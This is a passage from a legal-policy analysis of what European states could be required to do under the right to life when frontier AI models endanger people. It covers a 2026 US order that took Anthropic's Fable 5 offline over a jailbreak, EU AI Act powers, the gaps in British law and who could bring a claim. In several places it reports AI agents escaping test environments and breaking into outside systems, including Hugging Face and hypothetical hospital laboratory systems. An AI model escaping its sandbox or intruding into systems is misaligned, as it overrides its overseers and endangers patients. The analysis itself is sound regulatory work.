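Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead him to lift the restriction. If the government had been required to answer these questions when it issued the order, it would have had to compare Fable 5 with rival models beforehand or very soon afterwards.

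*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), by a former technology executive, proposes an independent agency with legal powers to do this. For an urgent threat, the agency would carry out a 72-hour review and could then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the danger, and the order would lapse unless the agency gave written reasons within 30 days. Courts could review the result. The agency could require a repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and restrict access for a more serious one.

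Rasser's timetable might not have restored Fable 5 any sooner, because a temporary order could last longer than Lutnick's, which lasted 18 days. It would also leave a model online for the first 72 hours, which might be too long if criminals were already using the bypass against a hospital. In such a case, it might be better to suspend the model at once but end the suspension after 72 hours unless the government gives the company its reasons and demonstrates the danger. For Anthropic, the 72 hours would have ended on the evening of Monday 15 June. The company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department that day, so the government could have shown them its evidence.

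The shutdown ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and its own foreign staff, but kept Fable 5 offline. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 100. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

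Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government's AI testing centre and the NSA had rejected earlier repairs as inadequate, according to an official quoted by Axios. The new filter was a suitable repair for the reported fault, and a milder order could have required it from the start. Anthropic could have blocked all cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 while it worked on the filter, since its apps already blocked many of them.

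Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls required more than the repair. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on the release of future ones. The department kept the right to reimpose controls. The promise about future models had little to do with the jailbreak, so a court deciding whether the halt was proportionate might have asked why Fable 5 should stay offline until Anthropic made that promise.

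The episode put pressure on other developers to follow the voluntary framework of 2 June. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. He also said that the department could send a letter of this kind without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

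Written reasons would also have been useful outside the United States. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and after the order it could say only that it was assessing the implications. European governments knew that American officials were alarmed, but the order contained no technical finding they could act on. If Lutnick had published even a short summary of the type of flaw and the systems at risk, those governments could have checked whether their hospitals used the affected software. Anyone who later brought an Article 2 claim would also have had a dated document showing what the governments knew.

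## What a European state could be required to do

A European state that knows of a real and immediate risk to life from an AI system has to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. In some cases an email to a few hospitals would be enough, while in others the state might have to stop people from using the system. The steps need not resemble the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026.

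### The range of measures

The possible measures run roughly from the mildest to the strongest:

1. *Demand information.* Officials ask the developer which organisations its agents have entered, or which hospitals use a faulty model.
2. *Test the system.* Government testers or independent experts find out whether the danger exists and how often the fault occurs.
3. *Issue a warning.* Health officials tell hospitals or the public what the system does wrong and how to guard against it.
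4. *Require a safeguard.* The developer has to repair a filter, or a hospital has to make a doctor confirm each message from the system.
5. *Restrict access.* The developer has to block one user, keep children out or switch off one function.
6. *Suspend release.* The developer has to keep a new model off the market, or withdraw one already on sale, until it fixes the fault.
7. *Stop internal use.* The developer has to stop running the model even inside the company.
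8. *Block a foreign service.* Internet providers have to cut off a service whose developer will not cooperate.

The order is only approximate, because blocking a foreign chatbot that few people use does less harm than withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on. A state can also skip the early steps. If AI agents have taken over a hospital's laboratory system, it would probably be unreasonable for officials to start by sending the developer a questionnaire.

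The European Court of Human Rights normally leaves the choice of measure to the state. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), a case about fatal mudslides in a town in the Caucasus, the Court said a state that fails to use one measure may still fulfil its duty by another. Russia lost because it had done almost nothing. It had neither repaired the town's damaged defences nor posted observers to raise the alarm.

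Because the duty must not become an impossible burden, a claimant who wanted a halt would have to explain why nothing milder would have worked. Suppose the invented insulin system, which overdoses patients with weak kidneys in three hospitals, would kill four of them a month. If a pharmacist checked every dose for those patients, the hospitals might prevent nine in ten of these deaths, leaving 0.4 a month. Switching the system off would prevent all four, but if the hospitals went back to paper charts, ordinary mistakes might kill one patient a month, so the halt would save fewer lives than the check.

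If the fault instead occurred at random, the pharmacists would have to check every dose for every patient. If the hospitals had too few pharmacists to do this, switching the system off might be the only reasonable measure. Even then, the state would have to stop its use only in the three hospitals, and would not have to withdraw the underlying model from everyone else who uses it.

A state would have to order the withdrawal of a whole model only if the model was dangerous wherever people used it and nobody could remove the danger in time. This might be the case if a simple jailbreak let ransomware gangs use the model to attack software in hundreds of hospitals, the software would take weeks to repair, and rival models could not be used for the same attacks.

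### The European Commission's powers

In the EU's 27 member states, the strongest powers over frontier models belong to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. A case can begin under *Article 90* of the AI Act, which lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel.

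A "concrete identifiable risk" means something close to a specific risk, since the panel has to name the developer's contact and describe the facts behind its suspicion. The risk does not have to be immediate, so the panel could issue an alert earlier than Article 2 would require a state to act. But the risk has to exist "at Union level", which probably excludes a fault confined to three hospitals.

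*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological and chemical incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks.

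Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing a request. If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

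In July, the Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's testers can demand the same access as the developer's own employees, including the model's weights, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would show what they are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

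This is the closest EU law comes to an operational measure against a frontier model, but the Commission needs at least preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A model could endanger patients even if its developer had followed every rule. The Commission could often find a possible breach, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer might also argue in court that an implementing regulation is meant to settle details and cannot create a power to halt a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers restriction and withdrawal.

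### What the Commission has done since August

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could deal with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. The Office therefore could not compel Anthropic to do anything when the United States acted against Fable 5 in June.

The Commission has since used its mildest power, the formal request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the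 recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that after the agents' break-ins OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. On 6 November, fifteen weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

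Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the request in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked complete information, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said requests for information always come first and the Commission could open investigations next.

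Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, although she thought such warnings might be marketing. By early December the Commission did not appear to have tested, restricted or recalled a frontier model under the Act. None of the known incidents endangered anyone's life, so Article 2 did not require the Commission to move faster. But if agents had broken into a hospital and left the way in open, fifteen weeks would have been far too long to wait to ask which European organisations they had entered.

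### What is left to a member state

France could not answer an Article 2 claim simply by saying that the power to withdraw a model belongs to the Commission. In *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999), a case about voting rights in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights held that states remain responsible for Convention rights after they transfer powers to European institutions. Otherwise nobody could be held responsible before the Court for what the Commission does.

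France could reasonably ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, a request the AI Act allows a national supervisory authority to make. A French authority could send the Commission the evidence from French hospitals. A state that knew of the danger and never asked would have a weak defence, but a claimant would find it hard to blame France for the model staying on sale if France had asked promptly and the Commission had refused.

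France would also have powers of its own. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises models and the products that model developers build on their own models, such as ChatGPT, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. If a software company had built the insulin system on an OpenAI model, a French authority could act against the insulin system without acting against the model. A state can also use data protection law, as Italy did against Replika. A state that runs hospitals can tell them to stop using a product immediately, without relying on the AI Act.

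### Britain's missing powers

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent law on frontier models. The press release for the September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. Developers work with AISI voluntarily, and it has no statutory power. British laws that could cover AI apply mainly once it is in use, so responsibility falls more on a system's users than on its designers.

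New powers would not solve every problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI but none specialises in it. According to the article, regulators told the Committee in February that they also needed more money and closer cooperation.

According to Mondaq's summary, the Committee wants a single independent body that could test AI systems, forbid their launch and order their withdrawal. It also wants to require developers of powerful models to submit them to AISI. Finally, it recommends banning the development of very powerful systems that might escape effective human control, which would address the diffuse risk that Article 2 mostly does not cover.

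Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline for a response has passed without the government committing to any of these proposals, and that the group has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister. The government could still accept some of the proposals in a late reply.

Emergency legislation could fill part of the gap quickly. On a Saturday in April 2025, Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct the running of a Scunthorpe steelworks whose owner was threatening to close its blast furnaces. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can also make temporary regulations without waiting for a new Act, if an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare has happened or is about to happen and existing law cannot deal with it in time. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament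 approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

With either method, the government could probably order a company in Britain to switch off a model within a day or two of learning of the danger. But an emergency law would not help if no one had reported the danger to ministers, and it could not create a team of testers overnight. AISI has the testers, but it gets access to a model only if the developer agrees. Britain's larger gap is therefore in the power to investigate models, which has to exist before the emergency.

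### Can a state plead a lack of power?

The Osman test covers only measures within the authorities' powers, so a British regulator with no authority to stop a release would not breach Article 2 by failing to stop it. But the claim is against the state, which includes Parliament, and under *Kurt* inadequate law only partly excuses the state.

A claimant could therefore argue that Britain should have created the missing power. The Committee's report would support this argument, because it meant that a committee of Britain's own Parliament had notified the government of the gap on 14 September 2026. The Court would also consider how long Britain had left the gap open, since Italy's delay in adopting its own regulation on polluted land counted against it in *Cannavacciuolo*.

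The government could answer that it had considered a new law and preferred the existing regulators, who know their own fields. The Court would respect that choice more than neglect, but the government's silence after the deadline makes the answer harder to give. A better defence would be that the missing power would not have saved the person who died. In most situations close to the threshold, somebody has to repair a hospital's software or confirm a message, and British authorities can already arrange that.

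The state's lack of power to demand information is a stronger basis for a claim. Suppose a developer knows that its agents can still get into the computer systems of a hospital in Leeds, and British officials never find out because no law requires the company to tell them. The state would be relying on ignorance that it could easily have prevented. Requiring developers to report such intrusions would not keep any product off the market, so the government could hardly call it an impossible burden.

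### A model from another country

Most frontier models come from American or Chinese companies. The AI Act applies to a foreign developer that puts its model on the EU market, so OpenAI has to answer the Commission's requests even though it is based in California. A developer that sold nothing in Europe could ignore the Commission, and a fine would be hard to collect.

A state can still block a service within its own territory, but this works much better against some dangers than others. A block could reduce the harm from a chatbot that encourages suicidal teenagers to kill themselves, although some of them would find a way round it. It would not stop an agent in a Californian test environment from breaking into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon, because the agent does not need French users. In that case, the effective measures are to fix the hospital's security flaw and ask the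 developer and the American government to stop the test.

A European state cannot make the American government agree. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), which concerned the investigation of three murders in Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must do what they reasonably can to cooperate, whether or not the cooperation succeeds. A court could well apply the same reasoning to preventing deaths, though the case did not concern prevention. France would then have to make the request and protect the hospital in the meantime, but it would not be at fault if the American government refused.

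### Internal use before release

The law is weakest for models the public cannot use, partly because the AI Act excludes testing before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers reach when models escape from tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a partial answer. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will treat the Act as applicable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face.

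If the courts accept this reading, the Commission's power begins when the model escapes, which is late but could still be useful. In the earlier example, where agents might re-enter a hospital's laboratory system when a test resumed, the first intrusion would already have brought the model under the Act. The Commission could then demand information and perhaps order interim measures before the second test. Keeping the model off the market would not help if the developer never meant to sell it, but the regulation lists that only as an example of an interim measure, so the Commission could try to order a pause in testing.

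A government has more control if the testing happens on its own territory, as it might in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect the public, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks that its work creates, and an inspector can prohibit an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. Parliament had factories and building sites in mind, and no inspector appears to have used this power to stop a software test. But if the risk to life were real and immediate, a government that had not considered using it would struggle to argue that it had no power to act.

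### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a state cannot retrieve them by ordering a recall. Recalls work for contaminated food because shops can remove it and buyers can throw it away, but some people who downloaded a dangerous model may want it because it is dangerous. The authorities could ask websites to remove the files, which would slow down casual users but do little about anyone who already had a copy.

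As with stolen weights, once the risk is immediate it is too late to take the measure that would have prevented it. The state's remaining duty would then be to protect what attackers could use the model against, or to control what else they would need. It could make hospitals repair vulnerable software within days, require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders, and watch people it has reason to think are planning an attack. This would be a long programme like the one the Court required of Italy.

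A state might be required to halt a model's release in one situation. Suppose a developer announces that it will publish a model on Friday. Tests have shown that the model can disable a type of blood-testing system that many hospitals use, and the police know that a ransomware gang is waiting for it. The authorities would know the source, the date and the attackers, and delaying publication by a few weeks would give the hospitals time to make repairs. The Commission's power to order interim measures suits this case, if it can find an apparent breach of the Act.

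Arab48 explains that the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those that pose systemic risk, so an open licence does not exempt the developer of such a model. However, a developer that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may not yet be able to find a breach involving an older model that people are already running on their own computers.

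### The developer's rights and the users' needs

A company can bring its own claim under the Convention, for example over interference with its property or the lack of a fair hearing. Before the Commission fines a developer, EU law requires it to set out its preliminary findings, give the developer at least 21 days to reply, and let it see the documents behind the findings. For restriction, withdrawal and recall, a recital to the Act, as reproduced by the unofficial legal database Springlex, refers to the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, but an authority can act first if health or safety makes the matter urgent.

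If lives are at risk, a court would probably accept a brief suspension before the hearing. It would be much less likely to accept one that lasted for weeks without reasons, as Anthropic's did. The state should have to show its evidence sooner when the measure is stronger.

A state would also have to respect users' rights. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, which hosts many people's websites, to block one of them. The European Court of Human Rights found that this breached the freedom of expression of a student who lost access to his own academic site. Blocking all of ChatGPT because of faulty advice on medicines could face the same objection, since OpenAI might be able to switch off that advice alone.

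Halting a system could be as dangerous for some users as the system itself. A hospital that relies on a model to page doctors at night could lose a patient on the first night without it, and Article 2 protects that patient as well. Anthropic's customers had almost no time to prepare for the shutdown in June. Before ordering a halt, a European government could reduce this risk by finding out which hospitals use the system and, if the danger allows, giving them a few days to return to their old methods.

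### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals directly with stopping AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16(4) requires each state that has joined to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure against certain uses of AI systems if it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

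The state must consider a moratorium but may decide against one. This duty concerns uses of AI, so it applies more naturally to a system that sets insulin doses than to the model underneath. Like the AI Act, the convention excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, but it makes an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights. A test in which AI agents might break into hospital computer systems could fall within that exception, so the convention may cover internal use that the AI Act does not.

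The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It did not have enough ratifications by the end of 2025. Britain has signed it but, according to Mondaq, had not ratified it when the Joint Committee reported, and the Committee asked the government for a timetable. No court enforces the treaty, but the European Court of Human Rights considers other treaties when it interprets the Convention, sometimes including ones the state has not ratified. A claimant might therefore cite Article 16(4) to argue that a reasonable government would at least have considered a halt.

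## Who could bring a claim

Under Article 34 of the Convention, individuals, groups of individuals and non-governmental organisations can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that a government has failed to protect life only if they claim to be victims of that failure. This requirement, known as victim status, means the alleged violation must directly affect them. It excludes the *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that someone brings on behalf of the public because they think a law or policy is wrong.

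*Potential victims* (2026), a note by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, distinguishes direct victims, indirect victims such as bereaved relatives, and potential victims, who fear a breach that has not happened yet. The Court would probably hear a claim from a parent whose child died after using a chatbot, or from a patient whose life was in danger because a cyberattack stopped her treatment. It would not hear one from a healthy citizen who fears an engineered pandemic or, as the law stands, from a campaign group complaining under Article 2 in its own name.

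### The bereaved parent

Parents can complain under Article 2 about their child's death even if they are not the child's legal heirs. The European Court of Human Rights' *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026) gives recent examples of which other relatives can complain. In a 2025 case against France, the Court accepted a stepmother who had raised the dead man since childhood, but not her brother. In a 2026 case against Italy, it accepted a dead man's uncle and nephew, but not his cousins. Parents in the Raines' position would therefore have victim status if their child had died in a member state, but they would still have to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger.

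Applicants could easily lose by applying too late. They normally have four months from the final decision of the national courts (six until 2022). If no national remedy could have helped, time runs from the events or from when the applicant learned of them. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), on toxic waste around Naples, seven bereaved relatives failed for this reason. The Court held that families should have understood the danger by the end of 2013, after Parliament had released the secret evidence and the government had begun to list the polluted municipalities. One applicant's relative died in January 2014, and the application arrived that October, about three months late.

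Parents may learn what their child told a chatbot only when they unlock a phone or a company hands over its records, and they could argue that the time limit should start then. But the Court relied on media coverage and official statements to decide what the Italian families should have known. The press has reported on deaths linked to chatbots since at least 2023, so a cautious lawyer would count from the date of death.

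A settlement with the AI company should not end the claim against the state. An applicant loses victim status if the national authorities acknowledge the breach and provide redress, and a company's payment is neither an acknowledgement nor redress from those authorities. Melanie Rabone's parents had already settled a negligence claim with the hospital trust when the UK Supreme Court upheld their Article 2 claim.

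### The hospital patient

If a patient dies because a cyberattack has stopped her treatment, her close relatives can complain, as the parent can. If she survives, she has to show that her life was in serious danger. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 2 to a diabetic in a precarious condition after medical staff refused him his usual insulin. It did not do so for former shipyard workers in Malta who had been exposed to asbestos for years but whose illnesses did not threaten their lives. A patient who missed an urgent transfusion during the attack on Synnovis would therefore have a much better claim than most of the patients whose outpatient appointments the London hospitals postponed.

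The government might reply that this was a complaint about hospital care, and in such cases the Court usually asks only whether the state has adequate rules. *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) makes an exception for patients who lose access to life-saving emergency treatment because of a systemic failure that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. A hospital that could not match blood for days because nobody had repaired a known flaw would be a plausible example.

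Victim status does not depend on whether an AI system or a person ran the attack. The patient's connection to the harm is the same in both cases, and her hospital records will usually prove it. Evidence about the AI system would matter later, when the Court asked what the state knew and how quickly it should have acted.

A patient who has not yet missed any treatment is a harder case. She might be in the hospital from the earlier example, where agents could re-enter the laboratory system when a test resumes on Monday. The Court has examined complaints from people who had not yet come to harm, including a family that Hungary had excluded from a witness protection programme. But it rejected a complaint from the Turkish politician Selahattin Demirtaş, who said that a newspaper article had put his life at risk. The patient's situation is closer to the Hungarian family's, because the authorities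 would know where the danger was and whom it threatened. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court postponed part of the dispute about victim status until it had decided whether the risk to life was real and imminent. It would probably do the same for this patient, so evidence that she was in danger would also show that she was a victim.

### The healthy citizen

A citizen who fears that someone will use an AI system to make a biological weapon is complaining about a future violation. The European Court of Human Rights allows such complaints only in "highly exceptional circumstances". The applicant must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation is likely to affect him personally, and suspicion or conjecture is not enough. The classic example is someone ordered deported to a country where he would probably face torture.

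A good reason to worry does not satisfy this test. In *A.M. and Others v. Poland* (2023), women who were pregnant or planned to be complained about a ruling that had restricted abortion. The Court rejected the complaint because none had produced medical evidence that she herself was likely to need an abortion that the ruling prevented. In *Le Mailloux v. France* (2020), a man complained that France was not doing enough to protect its population from Covid-19. The pandemic was already killing people, yet the Court refused to hear his complaint because he had not explained how the alleged failures affected his own health. A person who fears a pandemic that may never happen has a weaker claim than his.

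An older case, *Tauira and Others v. France*, is closer still. In 1995, residents of French Polynesia complained that France's decision to resume nuclear weapons tests there endangered their lives. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, held that they could not rely only on the inherent risks of nuclear power, since many human activities create risks. They would have needed to show in detail that inadequate precautions made harm to them sufficiently probable. In the invented example of a 1% yearly chance of a biological attack, each citizen's own risk of death was about 1.5 in a million.

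The citizen might argue that the rule is perverse because it turns him away when the danger threatens everyone. When the Court faced this argument over climate change, it replied that if a legitimate interest in removing a risk were enough to complain, virtually anybody would qualify and the test would not limit who could bring a claim.

Secret surveillance is the one area in which almost anyone can complain. If a country has no effective remedy against it, users of its phone and internet networks can challenge the law without proving that anyone spied on them. This exception offers only a weak analogy for a citizen who argues that he cannot know whether he is in danger because AI companies' test results are just as secret. The threat of surveillance already restricts how everyone communicates, whereas an undisclosed test result may describe a danger that never reaches him. In 2024 the Court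 refused to extend the exception to an applicant who feared misuse of his data in an Italian tax database.

The citizen's position would change if he were personally at risk. If the police learned that a group with a stolen model planned to release a virus in the Lyon metro, people who used the metro every day could show a personal risk. They would probably not know about the plot, so the first to complain might be relatives of people killed in the attack.

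### The campaign group

An association cannot die, so it has no right to life of its own, even if it has the expertise, money and patience that an individual often lacks. In *Cannavacciuolo* five associations argued that their members lived among the dumped waste and that the associations had campaigned against the dumping for years. The European Court of Human Rights praised associations' vital work as public watchdogs but rejected their complaints. Their members could have applied in their own names, as some residents had.

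The associations had hoped to benefit from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court set an especially high threshold for the four women, requiring each to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. Heatwaves had affected them, but the Court was not satisfied that any of them had a critical condition that reasonable precautions could not relieve, so all four women's claims failed.

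The association succeeded under a different test. To speak for others on climate change, a group has to satisfy three conditions:

- it is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there;
- its statutes dedicate it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there;
- it is genuinely qualified to represent people whose lives, health or well-being climate change specifically threatens.

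An association does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as a victim. It can therefore bring a claim even if all of its members are too remote from the harm to bring one. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for associations.

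If this rule applied to AI, a group campaigning against engineered pandemics could probably meet it. But the Court justified the rule by describing climate change as "a common concern of humankind" that requires generations to share the burden, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it confined the rule to climate change. In that case, Judge Krenc expressed "a certain bewilderment" that the law should treat climate and pollution so differently, according to *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a commentary from the London barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building. Judge Serghides thought the scale of the pollution justified applying the climate rule.

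A lawyer for an AI group could build on their opinions, since a pandemic or a loss of control over AI could also cross borders, harm people not yet born and be impossible to reverse. The science would be harder to argue, because governments had accepted the evidence on climate change in a treaty but have no comparable agreement on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The majority in *Cannavacciuolo* would not extend the rule to pollution that was already poisoning people, so the Court is unlikely to extend it to a disputed forecast.

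The restriction has one advantage for claimants in AI cases. In a 2025 case against Turkey, the Court held that the especially high threshold for individuals also applies only to climate change cases, so the parent and the patient have to meet only the ordinary test.

A group can still pay for and run a case that a patient brings, or ask to submit its own evidence to the Court, as the environmental group ClientEarth did in *Cannavacciuolo*. In exceptional circumstances, it can act for someone who could not apply and has nobody suitable to do so. The Court allowed two French child protection associations to complain on behalf of a girl whose parents had killed her. The same reasoning might help a group apply if a teenager in a state children's home died after months of conversations with a chatbot and no relative came forward.

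A group can also complain in its own name if a state withholds information from it. French associations campaigning about nuclear waste did so under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. A group that asked a government for its list of AI incidents at hospitals and was unlawfully refused would be a direct victim. Its claim would concern access to information rather than the right to life, but the list might show which patients could bring a right-to-life claim.

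### What could serve as the official list

The residents who succeeded in *Cannavacciuolo* lived in municipalities listed in government directives. Nine other applicants failed because they, or the relatives for whom they complained, had never lived in one. Two of them came from towns surrounded by listed municipalities, and argued that smoke and polluted water do not stop at a municipal boundary. The Court acknowledged this but said it did not have enough evidence that these applicants' homes were affected, and it would not second-guess the authorities' list.

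Sommardal's *A Landmark Judgment* criticises this part of the decision because the Court also found that Italy had not properly investigated where the pollution was. A government could benefit from its own failure if an incomplete list kept people out of court. The same problem would arise with AI if claimants had to rely on a list of dangerous systems and no authority had compiled one.

Some official records could help identify which places are in danger. EU law already requires member states to list the organisations whose networks are essential, including many hospitals, but being listed does not mean that a hospital is in danger. The AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in a public database, but its high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, and an entry will show only that a hospital uses a system. A warning from a national cybersecurity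 agency that named the hospitals running a vulnerable laboratory system would be much closer to the Italian directives, because it would connect particular places with a particular danger.

For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a regulator's finding that a named product is unsafe for a described group, such as users under 18. The Italian order against Replika came fairly close, since it identified the product and the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. After such a finding, a 15-year-old who used the product every day could say that the state had recognised the danger to people like her.

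Claimants may not always need a list, however. The Court relied on the list because it was the best available evidence that the Italian applicants lived in affected areas. Software often leaves better evidence of who was exposed than smoke does. A chat log shows what a user read and when, and a hospital's records show which patients were waiting for a blood test during an attack. These records are hard to get from the company or the hospital, so the state's power to demand them would matter to claimants as well as to regulators.

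No similar record exists for a citizen who fears a pandemic, because a list of people exposed to an unreleased virus would include the whole population.

The time limit for applying can also start to run when a person leaves the exposed group. One man in *Cannavacciuolo* had moved out of a listed municipality in 2002, so the Court treated the situation as over for him and his application as too late. If a company withdraws a dangerous chatbot, the danger to its users may likewise end that day. Anyone with a complaint about a continuing situation might then have only four months to apply to the Court if no national remedy was available.

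### National courts first

No Article 2 claim over a frontier AI system appears to have reached the European Court of Human Rights by early December 2026. One could be pending unnoticed, because the Court normally publishes little about an application before it asks the government to respond. Applicants must first use any available national remedies that could help them.

Applicants do not have to try remedies that would be useless. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Italian government argued that the residents should have sued for damages or complained to the environment minister. The Court answered that damages would not clean up the land and that the minister had full discretion to do nothing. The AI Act allows anyone to complain to a national supervisory authority about a breach. By the same reasoning, a patient would not have to wait for that authority if she had no personal right to make it act.

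In Britain, claimants would normally rely on the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets them sue public authorities in British courts for breaches of the Convention. The Act uses the victim test in Article 34, so the parent and the patient could sue, but the citizen and the campaign group could not. Claimants have one year to sue, though a court can extend this. A claim for judicial review, the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of official decisions, usually has to start within three months.

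The test for ordinary judicial review is wider: a claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the decision, and judges have often accepted that campaign groups have one. A group could ask a court to quash a minister's refusal to order an inquiry into an AI system on the ground that the minister had misunderstood the law or ignored an obviously relevant report. But it could not claim that the refusal breached Article 2, because Parliament also applied the victim test to Convention arguments in judicial review. As an exception, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body, can bring a Human Rights Act case without being a victim itself, provided that someone is or would be a victim of the breach.

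In a British case, Mathew Richards, a five-year-old who had been born prematurely, used this procedure over a landfill site near his home that was giving off hydrogen sulphide. The High Court accepted that the gas was harming him and set out what the Environment Agency had to do to protect his life. According to Francis Taylor Building, the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2022, essentially because he had sued before the agency had time to consider new health advice. A patient who sues the day after an AI company reports a fault could lose for the same reason, unless the danger was too urgent to give the regulator that time.

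The parent might first be heard at an inquest, a coroner's public inquiry into an unexplained or unnatural death. In 2022 a London coroner found that material on social media had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, and sent the companies and the government a report on preventing future deaths. A similar report about a chatbot would give a later family dated evidence of what the government knew.

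One of the strongest complaints about AI is that Parliament has not given regulators the power to test or halt a dangerous model. British courts cannot uphold this complaint, because the Human Rights Act does not treat a failure to pass a law as unlawful. A claimant whose case rested entirely on this complaint could argue that she had no effective remedy in Britain and apply directly to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. She would have to apply quickly, because the four-month time limit might already be running.

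### Interim measures

The Italian residents applied in 2014 and 2015 and won in 2025. A patient whose hospital will be open to attack on Monday cannot wait that long. Under Rule 39 of the Rules of Court, the Court can tell a state to act, or not to act, before it decides a case. Since 2024 the Rule has limited these interim measures to exceptional circumstances involving an "imminent risk of irreparable harm" to a Convention right. The Court can decide a request within hours, and it has held since 2005 that states must comply with the measures.

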